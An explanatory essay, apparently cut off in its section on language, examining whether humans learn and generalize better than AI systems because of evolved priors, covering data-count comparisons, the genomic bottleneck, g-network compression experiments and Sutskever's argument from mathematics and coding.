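# Do humans generalize better than AI because of evolved priors?

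## What a prior is, and what gap it is meant to explain

People learn many skills from far less experience than artificial intelligence (AI) systems need, and what they learn tends to hold up better when circumstances change. A large language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, learns mainly through pretraining, in which it predicts the next word across more text than a person could read or hear in thousands of lifetimes. Children learn to talk, reason and find their way around a kitchen from much less experience.

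Researchers disagree about the reason for this gap. One explanation is that children are born with useful evolved assumptions about the world, so they have less to learn. Another is that the brain has a better general way of learning, which would help even with problems our ancestors never faced. The two overlap, because the brain's way of learning also evolved, but they have different implications for what machines lack.

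### Why every learner needs a prior

A prior is whatever a learner assumes about a problem before seeing its data. The assumption may come from earlier learning or from evolution, and an evolved prior reaches the learner through the genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador thinks that most animal behavior is innate, meaning that it arises from inherited developmental rules and not from learning during the animal's life. In *A critique of pure learning* (2019), he illustrates the need for priors by asking what number follows 2, 4, 6, 8.

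The natural answer is 10. To see what that answer takes for granted, number the positions x = 1, 2, 3, 4. The straight line f(x) = 2x passes through all four points and gives 10 at the fifth. But so does every curve of the form

f(x) = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

pass through the same four points, because the added term is zero at each of them. At x = 5 that term equals 24c, so the prediction is 10 + 24c. Setting c to 4/3 gives 42, which is Zador's example of a bad answer, and other values of c give any number one likes. Four points cannot fix the five coefficients of such a curve.

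Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, the probability of a hypothesis after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by how well it predicts the data. The line and the curve both predict the four numbers perfectly, so the data don't change the learner's odds between them. Someone who answers 10 therefore already had a preference for simple rules. A tendency to prefer some solutions over others that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias. An engineer can give a program this bias by allowing only straight lines or by penalizing the higher powers of x.

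All learning requires priors, not just solving number puzzles. Zador cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that any learning procedure will do badly on some kinds of data, and concludes that every learning model must restrict what it can learn. A completely blank slate is therefore not a defensible view, and the dispute is over which priors people have and where they come from.

Priors can substitute for data. A learner that considers only straight lines needs two points. A more flexible one generally needs more, and with too few it may overfit, getting the training examples right and new cases wrong. But a prior can also rule out the true rule. If that rule were the curve that yields 42, a learner restricted to lines would never find it, however many numbers it saw.

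### How large the gap is

Arguments about people and machines often conflate three things: level of performance, which is how well a learner ends up doing a task; sample efficiency, which is how little data it needs to reach a given level of skill; and generalization, which is how well it performs on cases that differ from those it learned from. A system can perform extremely well yet need a huge amount of data to get there. DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the Grandmaster league of the strategy game StarCraft II after imitating about 18 years' worth of human games and then playing itself for the equivalent of 13,300 years, according to an estimate in a 2026 essay on the LessWrong forum. A person can become competitive at the game in well under a year.

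By late 2026 the strongest AI models outperform most people at mathematics and programming, so the gap at issue is in learning. AI researcher Ilya Sutskever claims that models generalize much worse than people do. This difference in generalization is hard to measure, though the amount of data each learns from is easier to count.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, and estimates a total of some 200 million tokens by adulthood. (A token is the unit in which language models process text, usually a word or part of one.) At 16 waking hours a day over 18 years, that rate gives about 210 million words, which is consistent with his estimate. Patel compares this with training runs of tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and describes the gap as "close to a million fold". A gap that large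 would require a training run near 200 trillion tokens. Developers of leading open models have reported between 15 and 40 trillion, or roughly 75,000 to 200,000 times the human figure.

The human figure may be too high. Two thousand words an hour comes to nearly 12 million a year, but the LessWrong essay cites measurements in which children under four heard only a few million adult words a year. Using the lower figure would widen the gap.

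A more serious difficulty is that the comparison does not hold skill fixed, although the definition of sample efficiency requires it. Training on trillions of tokens gives the model a familiarity with law, medicine and dozens of programming languages that no 18-year-old has. It is unclear how much smaller the ratio would be if the model only had to match the teenager. For early vocabulary, little of the gap may remain. Kuznetsova-Fantoni (2026), writing for the Russian science site N+1, reports on a network trained on audio from a thousand days of infants' language environment, whose vocabulary grew at a pace matching real children's. Vocabulary is a small part of what a child learns, however. Patel avoids the problem by arguing that the gap persists for each additional skill. An educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while developers pay hundreds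 of experts to produce examples for each new skill they want to add to a pretrained model.

The usual objection to these counts is that children take in much more than words. They see, hear, touch and move, and they often know what a thing is before they learn its name. Patel accepts this and puts the total, senses included, at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, which would cut the ratio to between a hundred and ten thousand. The LessWrong essay estimates the output of a human retina at about 10 million bits a second (an extrapolation from guinea pigs), adds a fifth for the second eye, and multiplies by 200 million waking seconds up to age 12. The result is about fifteen times the information in a text corpus of 40 trillion tokens, which would mean the child has more data than the model. The two estimates differ so much because there is no agreed way to convert a second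 of sight into tokens, and most seconds of sight closely resemble the one before.

The best reply is the case of blind and deaf people. In a comment on the essay, Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, says from memory that vision makes up more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain. Yet people blind from birth, and even deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else except where a missing sense is directly relevant. Patel makes the same argument and adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less language than 200 million tokens, but gives no count for signing. Byrnes also points out that anyone who counts a child's visual data should count the images that developers feed to models.

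This is strong evidence that the volume of sensory input doesn't explain human learning, but weaker evidence that the input is unimportant. A blind child still handles objects, moves among them and chooses what to explore next, and a small amount of that experience may be as useful for learning as a large amount of passive video.

### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

If data cannot account for the difference, priors are an obvious candidate, and philosophers have long debated where they come from. Nativists hold that minds start with much innate structure specific to domains such as language or number, while empiricists hold that minds start mainly with general ways of learning and get their knowledge of each domain from experience. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines* (2023), the philosopher Cameron Buckner compares a highly domain-specific innate detector, which responds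 only to flies and controls only the darting of a tongue, with a memory store that can record any experience.

Margolis and Laurence (2023), nativists who prefer the word "rationalists", hold in *Making sense of domain specificity* that nativists and empiricists are equally committed to some innate traits and agree that many others, if not most, are learned. Buckner, an empiricist, concurs. Present defenders of both positions therefore reject the common view that the debate is about whether anything is innate, or about genes against environment. The psychologist Gary Marcus has described cognition as a function of algorithms, representational formats, innate knowledge and experience, and has portrayed empiricists as setting representational formats and innate knowledge to zero and algorithms close to zero. Buckner thinks this is a caricature. When John Locke compared the mind to a blank surface,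 he meant that it began without ideas, and he took for granted inborn faculties such as memory.

Empiricists and nativists disagree about what belongs in the acquisition base, which is the term Margolis and Laurence (2024) use in *Concepts, Core Knowledge, and the Rationalism-Empiricism Debate* for all the unlearned psychological structures from which learning starts. Empiricists largely confine it to sensory and motor representations plus a few domain-general learning mechanisms. Nativists add abstract representations and learning mechanisms that each serve a single domain. Views differ by degree. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke proposes six innate systems, including ones for objects, places and number. *The Building Blocks of Thought* (Laurence and Margolis, 2024) defends a richer set of innate structures, including many concepts in many domains. Buckner thinks the successes of neural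 networks make it more plausible that rational thought can develop without any innate concepts.

Evidence for evolved priors is therefore not automatically evidence for nativism. For example, people might inherit a tendency to expect that things that look alike will behave alike. That would be an evolved prior, but an empiricist could accept it because it applies to almost everything.

### Priors at work in a video game

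Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people depend on their priors by removing the cues people need to use them. They built a simple browser game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and a pink enemy, collects a key and reaches a door. They told players only to use the arrow keys and finish as fast as possible. The researchers then redrew the game in several ways without changing its underlying structure, goal or shortest route. A new group of 120 people recruited online played each version.

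| Version of the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects and ladders appear as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Pictures mislead (spikes look like ice cream, ladders like fire) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Plain blocks sit among many decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| Background resembles platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| As above, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
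| All main object cues masked together | about 20 | 40 |

When every main object cue was removed, completion time rose from under 2 minutes to over 20, and players' movements became almost random. Many said they could finish only by memorizing the level. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, which suggests that the average understates the difficulty. General assumptions mattered more than specific knowledge, such as what a key is for. Hiding which things were objects, or making similar things look different, slowed players more than removing the pictures' meanings.

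To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to look at, Dubey and colleagues ran a reinforcement learning agent, a program that learns by trial and error from rewards, on a smaller version of the game. Masking meanings, objects or usable surfaces made no significant difference to the agent. Masking similarity nearly doubled the number of actions it needed, probably because its type of neural network has a built-in bias, itself a prior, toward treating similar patterns alike.

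A pilot experiment gives some idea of how much of the gap these cues explain. In a small game, people needed about 3,000 key presses, and about 6,500 once new textures hid what things were and what one could do with them. The agent took about 4 million either way. Masking the cues cut the human advantage from roughly 1,300-fold to 600-fold. The large advantage that remained cannot be credited to a better learning algorithm either, because the players kept other priors, such as expectations about gravity and about what the arrow keys do.

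Priors also misled people. In another small game, with a robot and a princess, 30 players went straight to the princess and missed the rewards hidden elsewhere. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

None of this shows that the priors are innate. The players were not infants, and nobody is born knowing that keys open doors. Dubey and colleagues do note that the cues whose removal hurt players most correspond to abilities that appear earliest in childhood. Infants seem to expect objects to move as connected wholes by about 2 months and group things by similarity at 3 to 5 months, while quick recognition of particular objects comes at 18 to 24 months. An inherited notion of objects would explain that order, but learning would explain it about as well, because a general learner should first pick up the assumptions it can use most often.

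Nativists rely on experiments with younger subjects. Cain, in *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, describes a classic one from 1985, in which 4-month-olds watched a screen swing through a half circle until they lost interest. The experimenters then placed a block in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen appeared to pass through the block than when the block stopped it, as if they expected the hidden block to still be there. Nativists argue that infants this young have had no chance to learn this by handling objects. But the infants have spent around 4 million seconds awake and looking, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those a good general learner would need.

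## The genomic bottleneck: how much evolution can write into a brain

A 4-month-old infant has already had millions of seconds to learn, but many animals behave competently within hours of birth. Zador argues that this is too soon for them to have learned how, so much of their behavior must be innate. The genome has to encode any innate wiring, but it is far too small to list the brain's connections. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, the genome must contain compact rules for wiring a brain, and these rules may generalize better than a list would.

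### Behavior that comes too early to be learned

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Many animals function effectively within about 12 days of birth, and some within little more than a day. Even a very good learning algorithm would have little experience to learn from in a day.

A colt's early competence might just reflect fast learning. Burrowing mice provide better evidence of innate behavior, since experimenters can separate what the mice inherit from how they grow up. The oldfield mouse digs a long burrow with a nest chamber and an escape tunnel that stops just short of the surface, according to *Behavioral genetics and genomics*. Its close relative the deer mouse digs a short, simple burrow. Zador cites experiments in which mothers of one species raised pups of the other, and the pups grew up to dig like their biological parents. Mice bred in laboratories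 for several generations also dig their species' burrow. *Peromyscus mice as a model for studying natural variation* attributes the oldfield mouse's complex burrow to changes at probably only a handful of places in the genome, some affecting the length of the entrance and others the escape tunnel.

Natural selection should favor such head starts. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults. One has 98% of its adult ability at birth, while the other has 50% and needs a month to learn the rest. The first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive the month and its generations are shorter. Selection favors learning when it leads to better performance than instinct could. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local groves are.

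This argument applies less well to people than to other animals, which is its main weakness in a comparison with AI. Zador himself writes that "humans are an outlier" because we have such a long period of immaturity, though he raises the point to show that other animals are even harder to explain by learning than children are. Human newborns can do very little, and the skills in which people most clearly outlearn machines include driving and programming, which none of our distant ancestors practiced. A spider's hunting routine is therefore weak evidence about how someone learns a programming language.

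Zador argues that people build on a foundation they share with other mammals. He knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any basic principle that a mouse brain lacks. Modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years ago, so language and reasoning may have been fairly easy to add. But the shared foundation could equally be a good general learning algorithm or a stock of useful assumptions. Zador notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have similar wiring. He suggests that one standard circuit may support a wide variety of tasks, which is compatible with empiricism.

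He also supported his case with what AI could not do in 2019. He wrote that neural networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense, which is no longer true of language and reasoning. His remark that nobody could build a machine to load a dishwasher is less out of date. Patel wrote in 2026 that robots still could not do complex, open-ended tasks, even with millions of hours of demonstrations.

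More importantly, larger language models need less data than smaller ones to reach the same level of performance. Zador attributed large networks' need for data to their many adjustable connections, which generally take more examples to set. Having fewer free parameters is therefore not enough to make a learner data-efficient, which weakens one reason for expecting a small genome to help.

### Why a genome cannot hold a wiring list

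Zador takes the human brain to have about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. Picking out one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes log₂(10¹¹), or about 37 bits. A complete list would therefore need

10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits.

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. There are four kinds of letter, so each carries 2 bits, and the genome can hold at most

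3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits.

The list is about 600,000 times too big for the genome, even if the whole genome described only the brain. Zador's paper puts the shortfall at "at least six orders of magnitude", or a factor of a million or more, which slightly overstates his own figures. Two 2024 papers that Zador co-wrote give similar estimates. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues) counts only the cortex and gives five to six orders, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues) gives six. The argument holds whichever figure is right, because even a thousandfold shortfall would rule out a list.

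For a very small brain, the genome has enough room to specify every connection. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table marking every possible connection as present or absent takes 302², or about 91,000 bits. Its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring.

A genome has to specify the wiring of a large brain through rules. "Connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbors" is enough to wire a grid of any size. Another of Zador's examples is to take the rules of the board game Go and find the network that plays it as well as possible. That instruction is also short, but it leaves finding the network entirely to a later search. Both instructions would fit in a genome. The genome's limited size therefore shows that brain wiring starts from compact instructions, but not whether those instructions contain assumptions about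 the world or a procedure for learning about it.

The genome's instructions also don't have to cover everything that happens as a brain grows, because much of it can follow from physics and chemistry. In *The Genomic Code*, Mitchell and Cheney (2024) compare the genome to the compressed middle layer of a neural network that generates images, with the growing embryo as the decoder. They reject the popular picture of the genome as a blueprint, since no part of the genome corresponds to a particular part of the body.

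The most speculative step in Zador's argument is that a compact genome leads to better generalization. He suggests that the bottleneck acts as a regularizer, a constraint that discourages a learner from fitting accidental patterns in its data. A genome too small to store the details of each ancestor's surroundings might keep only the rules that worked in many environments. He adds that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, so ours could have been larger, and its small size may be an advantage.

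The lungfish is weak evidence, because a longer genome need not contain more useful information. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, estimate that natural selection weeds out changes in about that share of our DNA. If most of the rest does little, human evolution did not run out of space in the genome. The limit may instead be how much DNA natural selection can protect from harmful mutations.

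### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Whether compact rules can produce a working network, and whether that network generalizes better, are questions for experiment. Shuvaev and colleagues used two artificial networks. The p-network, for "phenotype", does a task such as recognizing images. The much smaller g-network, for "genome", generates the p-network's weights, the numbers that set the strength of each connection. Training works like this:

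1. Each neuron in the p-network gets a unique label made of zeros and ones. In the simplest experiment the label has ten digits.
2. The p-network starts with random weights and trains briefly on its task.
3. The g-network receives the labels of two neurons and outputs one number, its estimate of the weight between them. It trains until its estimates come close to the weights that the p-network has just learned.
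4. The g-network generates a full set of weights. These replace the p-network's own, and the p-network trains again from there.

The researchers repeated the cycle 500 times. They then tested a p-network fresh from the g-network, before any further training, and treated its score as innate ability. In principle they wanted to minimize

J = E₀(G) + λH(G),

where E₀(G) is the error of the untrained p-network, H(G) is the information in the genome G, and λ sets how much a larger genome counts against it. In practice they chose a size for the g-network and minimized the error.

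The first experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs. Both have ten categories, so a network with random weights gets about 10% right on either.

| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after ordinary full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| MNIST | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
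| CIFAR-10 | 146-fold | 72% | 89% |
| CIFAR-10 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

At 322-fold compression, fewer than 2,000 numbers in the g-networks encoded about 636,000 in the p-network. Shuffling the generated weights reduced accuracy to chance, so their arrangement mattered, not just their typical sizes.

This is good evidence that a small genome can give a network substantial ability at birth. It is much weaker evidence that a genome can speed up later learning. On CIFAR-10, the compressed networks started at a higher level but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same level. If human evolution worked only in this way, it would explain why babies don't start from nothing, but not why adults learn new skills from so few examples.

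The head start also required 5,000 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images, ten in each of 500 cycles. The data requirement had moved from the individual to its ancestors, which is what Zador thinks happened in nature.

A prior is most useful when it helps with new tasks, and here the results were mixed. A g-network trained on digits did not help with Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. The p-network learned somewhat more slowly than one with random weights, perhaps because it first had to unlearn the digits. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to photographs of house numbers worked better. Directly copying all nine layers of the trained network cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and the g-network's version did equally well with 92 times fewer numbers.

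Compression did better than direct copying when the researchers transferred only the early layers, which detect simple visual features. A network that inherited only the first layer reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 with direct copying. Inheriting only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch, presumably because those layers were specific to the original categories. Compression therefore seems to help with features that many tasks share, but it can hurt when the inherited features are too specialized.

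The result that most resembles human flexibility comes from HalfCheetah, a simulated animal that earns rewards for running fast. Ordinary training often produced strange solutions, such as tumbling or sliding upside down, while agents that started from a g-network ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by 50%, all the agents did badly at first. Those that started from a g-network recovered within several hundred attempts, but those that started from a directly copied network took much longer. The g-network was only 4.9 times smaller than the network it generated, so this bottleneck was mild compared with the human one. The advantage also seems to have come from avoiding odd habits that the other agents had to unlearn, and it is unclear how often that would matter in other tasks.

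The experiments simplify biology in ways that favor the g-network. Its training passes on what each p-network learned, whereas animals don't write learned connections into their DNA. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic. The image networks for CIFAR-10 also had a layout that engineers designed for vision, which the compression figures don't count. Work by Stöckl, Lang and Maass, described in *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025), partly answers the first concern. They applied evolutionary search to the connection probabilities between types of neuron and obtained networks with innate control of movement.

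Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on two memory tasks in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*. In one, a network read a stream of zeros and ones and had to tell whether the sum of the last few digits was odd or even. Each time the task got longer, they added another copy of the same module. When they trained the links between modules directly, the number of trainable parameters grew in proportion to the length of the task and to the square of the module size. When a g-network generated the links, the number hardly changed as the task got longer.

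When the researchers added random noise to the weights, networks with modules of fewer than 60 neurons also kept more of their accuracy if a g-network had wired them. But some g-networks were slow to start learning, depending on their random initial weights, and direct training had much less of this problem. The study supports the claim that compact rules can build large networks that tolerate noise. But having fewer parameters and tolerating noise don't imply that a network needs less data or copes better with unfamiliar problems, so the study provides little evidence about human sample efficiency.

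### Is pretraining AI's version of evolution?

If evolution does some of the learning for each newborn, the usual comparison between people and machines may be unfair. Zador points out that a network that starts with random weights must acquire both what an animal inherits and what the animal learns during its life. He suggests that training on labeled examples, usually called "supervised learning", could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution". Defenders of today's AI similarly argue that a language model's pretraining on trillions of words corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of evolution, so we should compare a person's learning only with what the model learns after pretraining.

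Patel replies that the genome is far too small for this. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1–2% codes for proteins, while the parameters of the largest models take up thousands of gigabytes. He thinks evolution more likely found good settings and loss functions for a brain that does the equivalent of parameter training during life.

His figure of three gigabytes for the genome is too high. That is the size of a text file that stores each of the genome's 3 billion letters as one byte, or 8 bits. A letter carries only 2 bits, so the genome holds at most 0.75 GB, a quarter of his figure, which strengthens his argument.

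However, the protein-coding share is a poor measure of how much the genome contributes to the brain. It would be only about 7.5 to 15 megabytes (MB). Proteins are the brain's materials, but the instructions for when and where cells make them are mostly in other DNA. Mitchell and Cheney consider these regulatory sequences at least as important as the proteins.

Recent human evolution suggests that small changes to regulatory DNA may have large effects on a brain. Geneticists have identified about 3,000 stretches of DNA that stayed nearly the same in other animals but changed quickly in the human lineage. According to *An ancient enhancer rapidly evolving in the human lineage promotes neural development*, 96% of them lie outside the protein-coding regions, and almost half may be enhancers, which increase the activity of particular genes. In mice, the human version of one enhancer appears to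 make the cells that produce neurons multiply more and the cortex grow larger. All 3,000 stretches, at an average of 260 letters each, would fit in less than 0.2 MB.

A better measure is the share of the genome that natural selection preserves, whether or not it codes for protein. Rands and colleagues estimated this share at 8.2%, or about 60 MB. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares 240 mammal species and gives about 13%, or nearly 100 MB. Both figures include instructions for the liver and the skeleton as well as the brain. Even 100 MB is only one ten-thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model, so Patel is right that no genome could store such a model's parameters one by one.

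A genome would have to store them in compressed form. Shuvaev and colleagues compressed a network that played the video game BeamRider about 3,500-fold with little loss of initial skill, so ratios of this order are possible for some networks. But a simple shooting game requires far less knowledge than a language model has. A model that can answer questions about law, medicine and history has to store many unrelated facts, which no short wiring rule will generate.

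A newborn doesn't need facts about law, though, and a useful prior can take up very little room. For example, convolutional networks, a common design for image recognition, apply the same small detector at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears. An engineer can write that rule in a few lines of code, and the network no longer has to learn it from examples. Patel's argument therefore refutes the claim that evolution gave us something like a pretrained model, but evolution could still have given us assumptions that save a great deal of data.

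Pretraining also differs from evolution in what carries over from one generation to the next. Mineault and colleagues point out that developers usually train each major new model from scratch, and that GPT-4 did not build on what GPT-3 had learned. Animals inherit a compressed record of what worked for their ancestors, and each generation can add to it. Starting a new model from an old one's weights does preserve earlier learning, but it carries over all the details because there is no bottleneck to filter them.

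Zador infers from the genome's small size that evolution has distilled useful rules, while Patel infers that evolution cannot have supplied much knowledge. In a conversation summarized in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agreed with Patel that DNA achieves a miraculous compression and that it contains learning algorithms, among other things. These positions are compatible, since a rule for how a brain learns from faces is both an evolved prior and part of a learning procedure.

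*Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) goes further, predicting that species under tighter genomic constraints will depend more on experience after birth, because learning must make up for whatever the genome cannot specify. Humans and worms fit this prediction. Colts are harder to reconcile with it, because they walk within hours of birth even though a horse's genome is also far too small to list its brain's connections.

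## Sutskever's argument from mathematics and coding

Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made this argument in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever*. Natural selection had millions of generations to build walking into colts, but programming is too recent for it to have built into people. If people still learn programming from far less data than machines do, an evolved prior looks like a poor explanation.

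### The argument and its hedges

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably.
2. These skills did not exist until recently.
3. Evolution can install a specific prior only for abilities that helped our ancestors over a very long time.
4. So people probably have a better general way of learning, or "better machine learning, period".

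Sutskever grants that the case for evolved priors is strong in vision, hearing and locomotion. Robots can become dexterous after huge amounts of simulated practice, but he thinks nobody is close to training one in the real world to pick up a new skill as fast as a person does. All our ancestors had to move well, so he suggests we may have "some unbelievable prior" for movement. On vision, he recalls that at five he could recognize cars well enough to drive, even though a five-year-old spends most of the day at home and sees little variety.

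Sutskever thinks that whatever makes people good at learning is "probably not so much a complicated prior" as something more fundamental. He allows that neurons may do more computing than we think, in which case some of the human advantage could come from raw computing power and be harder for engineers to copy. He has opinions about the principle behind human learning but declines to name it, because companies no longer discuss all such ideas freely. People outside his company can therefore test only his argument that the principle exists. The Decoder (2025) reported that he clarified a few days later that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing.

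### How well people learn mathematics and code

Many people find mathematics hard. In 2022, the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tested 15-year-olds who had taken roughly nine years of mathematics lessons, and about 31% scored below its baseline level.

In the interview, Patel said that models are obviously better than the average person at language, mathematics and coding, and asked whether they are also better at learning. Sutskever replied that people are far better, and that this was what he had meant. He had earlier compared two students. One practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorizes every technique and becomes one of the best, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel expected the second to have the better career, and Sutskever agreed. He thinks models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest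 problem they can find and generate variations.

Patel then asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered that such students have "it", a quality he had seen in a fellow undergraduate. This explains little. Someone who picks up competitive programming in 100 hours has already spent 15 years or more learning to read, count, plan and follow instructions, and much of their apparent speed may come from that earlier learning. Both students also belong to the same species, so a prior that everyone inherits can't explain the difference between them. The story shows that practice transfers better for some learners than for others, but it doesn't help determine what evolution contributed.

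Models also start with earlier learning, from pretraining on far more text than any student reads, so counting earlier learning for both people and models doesn't remove the human advantage. It is hard to say how large that advantage is, and Sutskever offers no measurement of people and models learning the same new mathematics from the same lessons. His main example of unreliability is a model that fixes one bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Models have become much better at programming since he gave this example. The first premise is probably true, but the evidence for it is mostly a comparison of total training data, which doesn't compare people and models at the same level of skill.

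### Old abilities behind new skills

The second premise is well supported. People have written numbers down for about 5,000 years and programmed electronic computers for less than a century. Some evolution can happen in 5,000 years, since the ability of some adults to digest milk spread on about that timescale. But most people could not read until the last two centuries, so selection for school mathematics had little chance to work.

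The third premise has a bigger problem, because an old prior can help with a new skill. Sutskever himself suggests that teenagers learn to drive in about 10 hours partly because they inherit good vision, even though cars are nearly as recent as computers. Mathematicians and programmers may also be drawing on something inherited, and he gives no reason to think they aren't.

For mathematics, the obvious candidate for an evolved prior is the number sense, an ability to judge roughly how many things there are without counting. *Large number discrimination in 6-month-old infants* (Xu and Spelke, 2000) reports that babies who were shown pictures of 8 dots until they lost interest then looked longer at 16 dots. They did not react to the difference between 8 and 12. The experiment controlled for other cues, such as total area. *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers* (Izard, Sann and colleagues,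 2009) tested babies who were about two days old on average. They heard sequences of 4 or 12 sounds and looked longer at pictures that contained the same number of objects. These babies had had very little time to learn, so this is better evidence of innateness than the swinging-screen experiment with 4-month-olds.

The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene argues that arithmetic builds on this sense of approximate quantity. With Pica and colleagues, in *Exact and approximate arithmetic in an Amazonian indigene group* (2004), he tested speakers of Mundurukú, a language with no words for exact numbers above about five. They compared and added large quantities approximately about as well as French speakers did, but were much worse at exact subtraction. Evolution therefore seems to supply a sense of approximate quantity, while exact arithmetic requires culture. This sense may help children understand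 what number words are about, but six-month-olds can't use it to tell 8 from 12, and algebra requires far more than it provides.

Dehaene and Laurent Cohen proposed a more general account in *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007). According to their neuronal recycling hypothesis, a new skill takes over brain circuits that evolved for something similar and keeps some of their biases. Their strongest example is reading. Readers of very different scripts use nearly the same patch of the left visual cortex, close to areas that recognize objects and faces, even though writing is far too recent for a reading circuit to have evolved. *Origins of the brain networks for advanced mathematics in expert mathematicians* (Amalric and Dehaene, 2016) reports a similar pattern in brain scans of 15 mathematicians and 15 academics from other fields. In the mathematicians, advanced mathematics activated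 areas that respond to simple numbers in both groups, and it made little use of the language areas.

Brain scans of programmers also suggest that coding reuses brain areas that serve other tasks. Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues (2020), in *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions*, asked people to work out what short programs would do. The programs were in either Python or ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. Reading code strongly activated the multiple demand network, a set of frontal and parietal areas that respond to many kinds of difficult task. The brain's language areas responded somewhat to Python and hardly at all to ScratchJr.

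In *Learning to Program "Recycles" Preexisting Frontoparietal Population Codes of Logical Algorithms*, Liu and Bedny (2025) scanned the brains of 22 students before and after their first Python course. Before the course, plain English descriptions of programs activated the same network that Python code activated afterward. Activity patterns in that network already distinguished "for" loops, which repeat a step, from "if" conditions, which choose between steps.

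These results weaken the third premise, since programming depends on abilities that people had before they learned to program. But they don't favor a detailed evolved prior, because a network that handles many kinds of difficult problem is close to the general learning ability Sutskever has in mind. The scans also don't show that the students' grasp of loops and conditions was innate, since college students have had years of practice following recipes and instructions that begin with "if".

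People designed mathematics and programming languages for other people, which also sets them apart from most new problems. Early programmers entered instructions as numeric codes. Later languages used words such as "if" and "while" because people found them easier, and notations that few could learn tended to die out. Learning a system quickly is weaker evidence of a general learning ability when the system was built to suit human priors than when it is arbitrary. In Dubey and colleagues' video game experiments, people took more than ten times as long once the familiar cues were gone.

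This objection has limits too. People can change their notation, but they can't change which numbers are prime, and students manage to learn parts of mathematics that nobody would have designed to be easy. People also kept a large advantage over the game-playing agent when new textures hid what the objects were. Good design and reused abilities probably explain part of the human advantage in mathematics and coding, but nobody has measured how much.

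### Language, the disputed case

Sutskever lists language alongside mathematics and coding, then says his point applies "especially" to the other two. His caution makes sense, because the second premise is doubtful for language. People have probably been talking for at least 100,000 years, which may have been long enough for a specific prior to evolve.

The best-known argument for such a prior is the poverty of the stimulus, which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) explains that the speech a child hears is consistent with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably arrive at the same complex rules. Similarly, the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 could continue with any number.

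English questions are the standard example. "The dog is hungry" becomes "Is the dog hungry?", so a child might conclude that the first "is" moves to the front. Applied to "The dog that is barking is hungry", this rule gives "Is the dog that barking is hungry?" The correct rule moves the "is" of the main clause, which requires the child to treat the sentence as nested phrases rather than a string of words. Simple questions fit both rules, but young children hardly ever make the mistake. Chomsky concluded that children are born with constraints specific to language, which he called universal grammar. The argument shows that children need some prior, but it is much less clear whether that prior is specific to language, since a general preference for nested structure might also lead them to the correct rule.

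Large language models have no obvious built-in bias toward human grammar and still learn it, so training on trillions of words can make up for the lack of a specific prior. But toddlers begin producing understandable sentences after hearing only some 10 to 30 million words, according to the cognitive scientist Michael Frank, quoted in *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). Frank says that training GPT-2, an early language model, on 30 million words yields "a nonsense generator".

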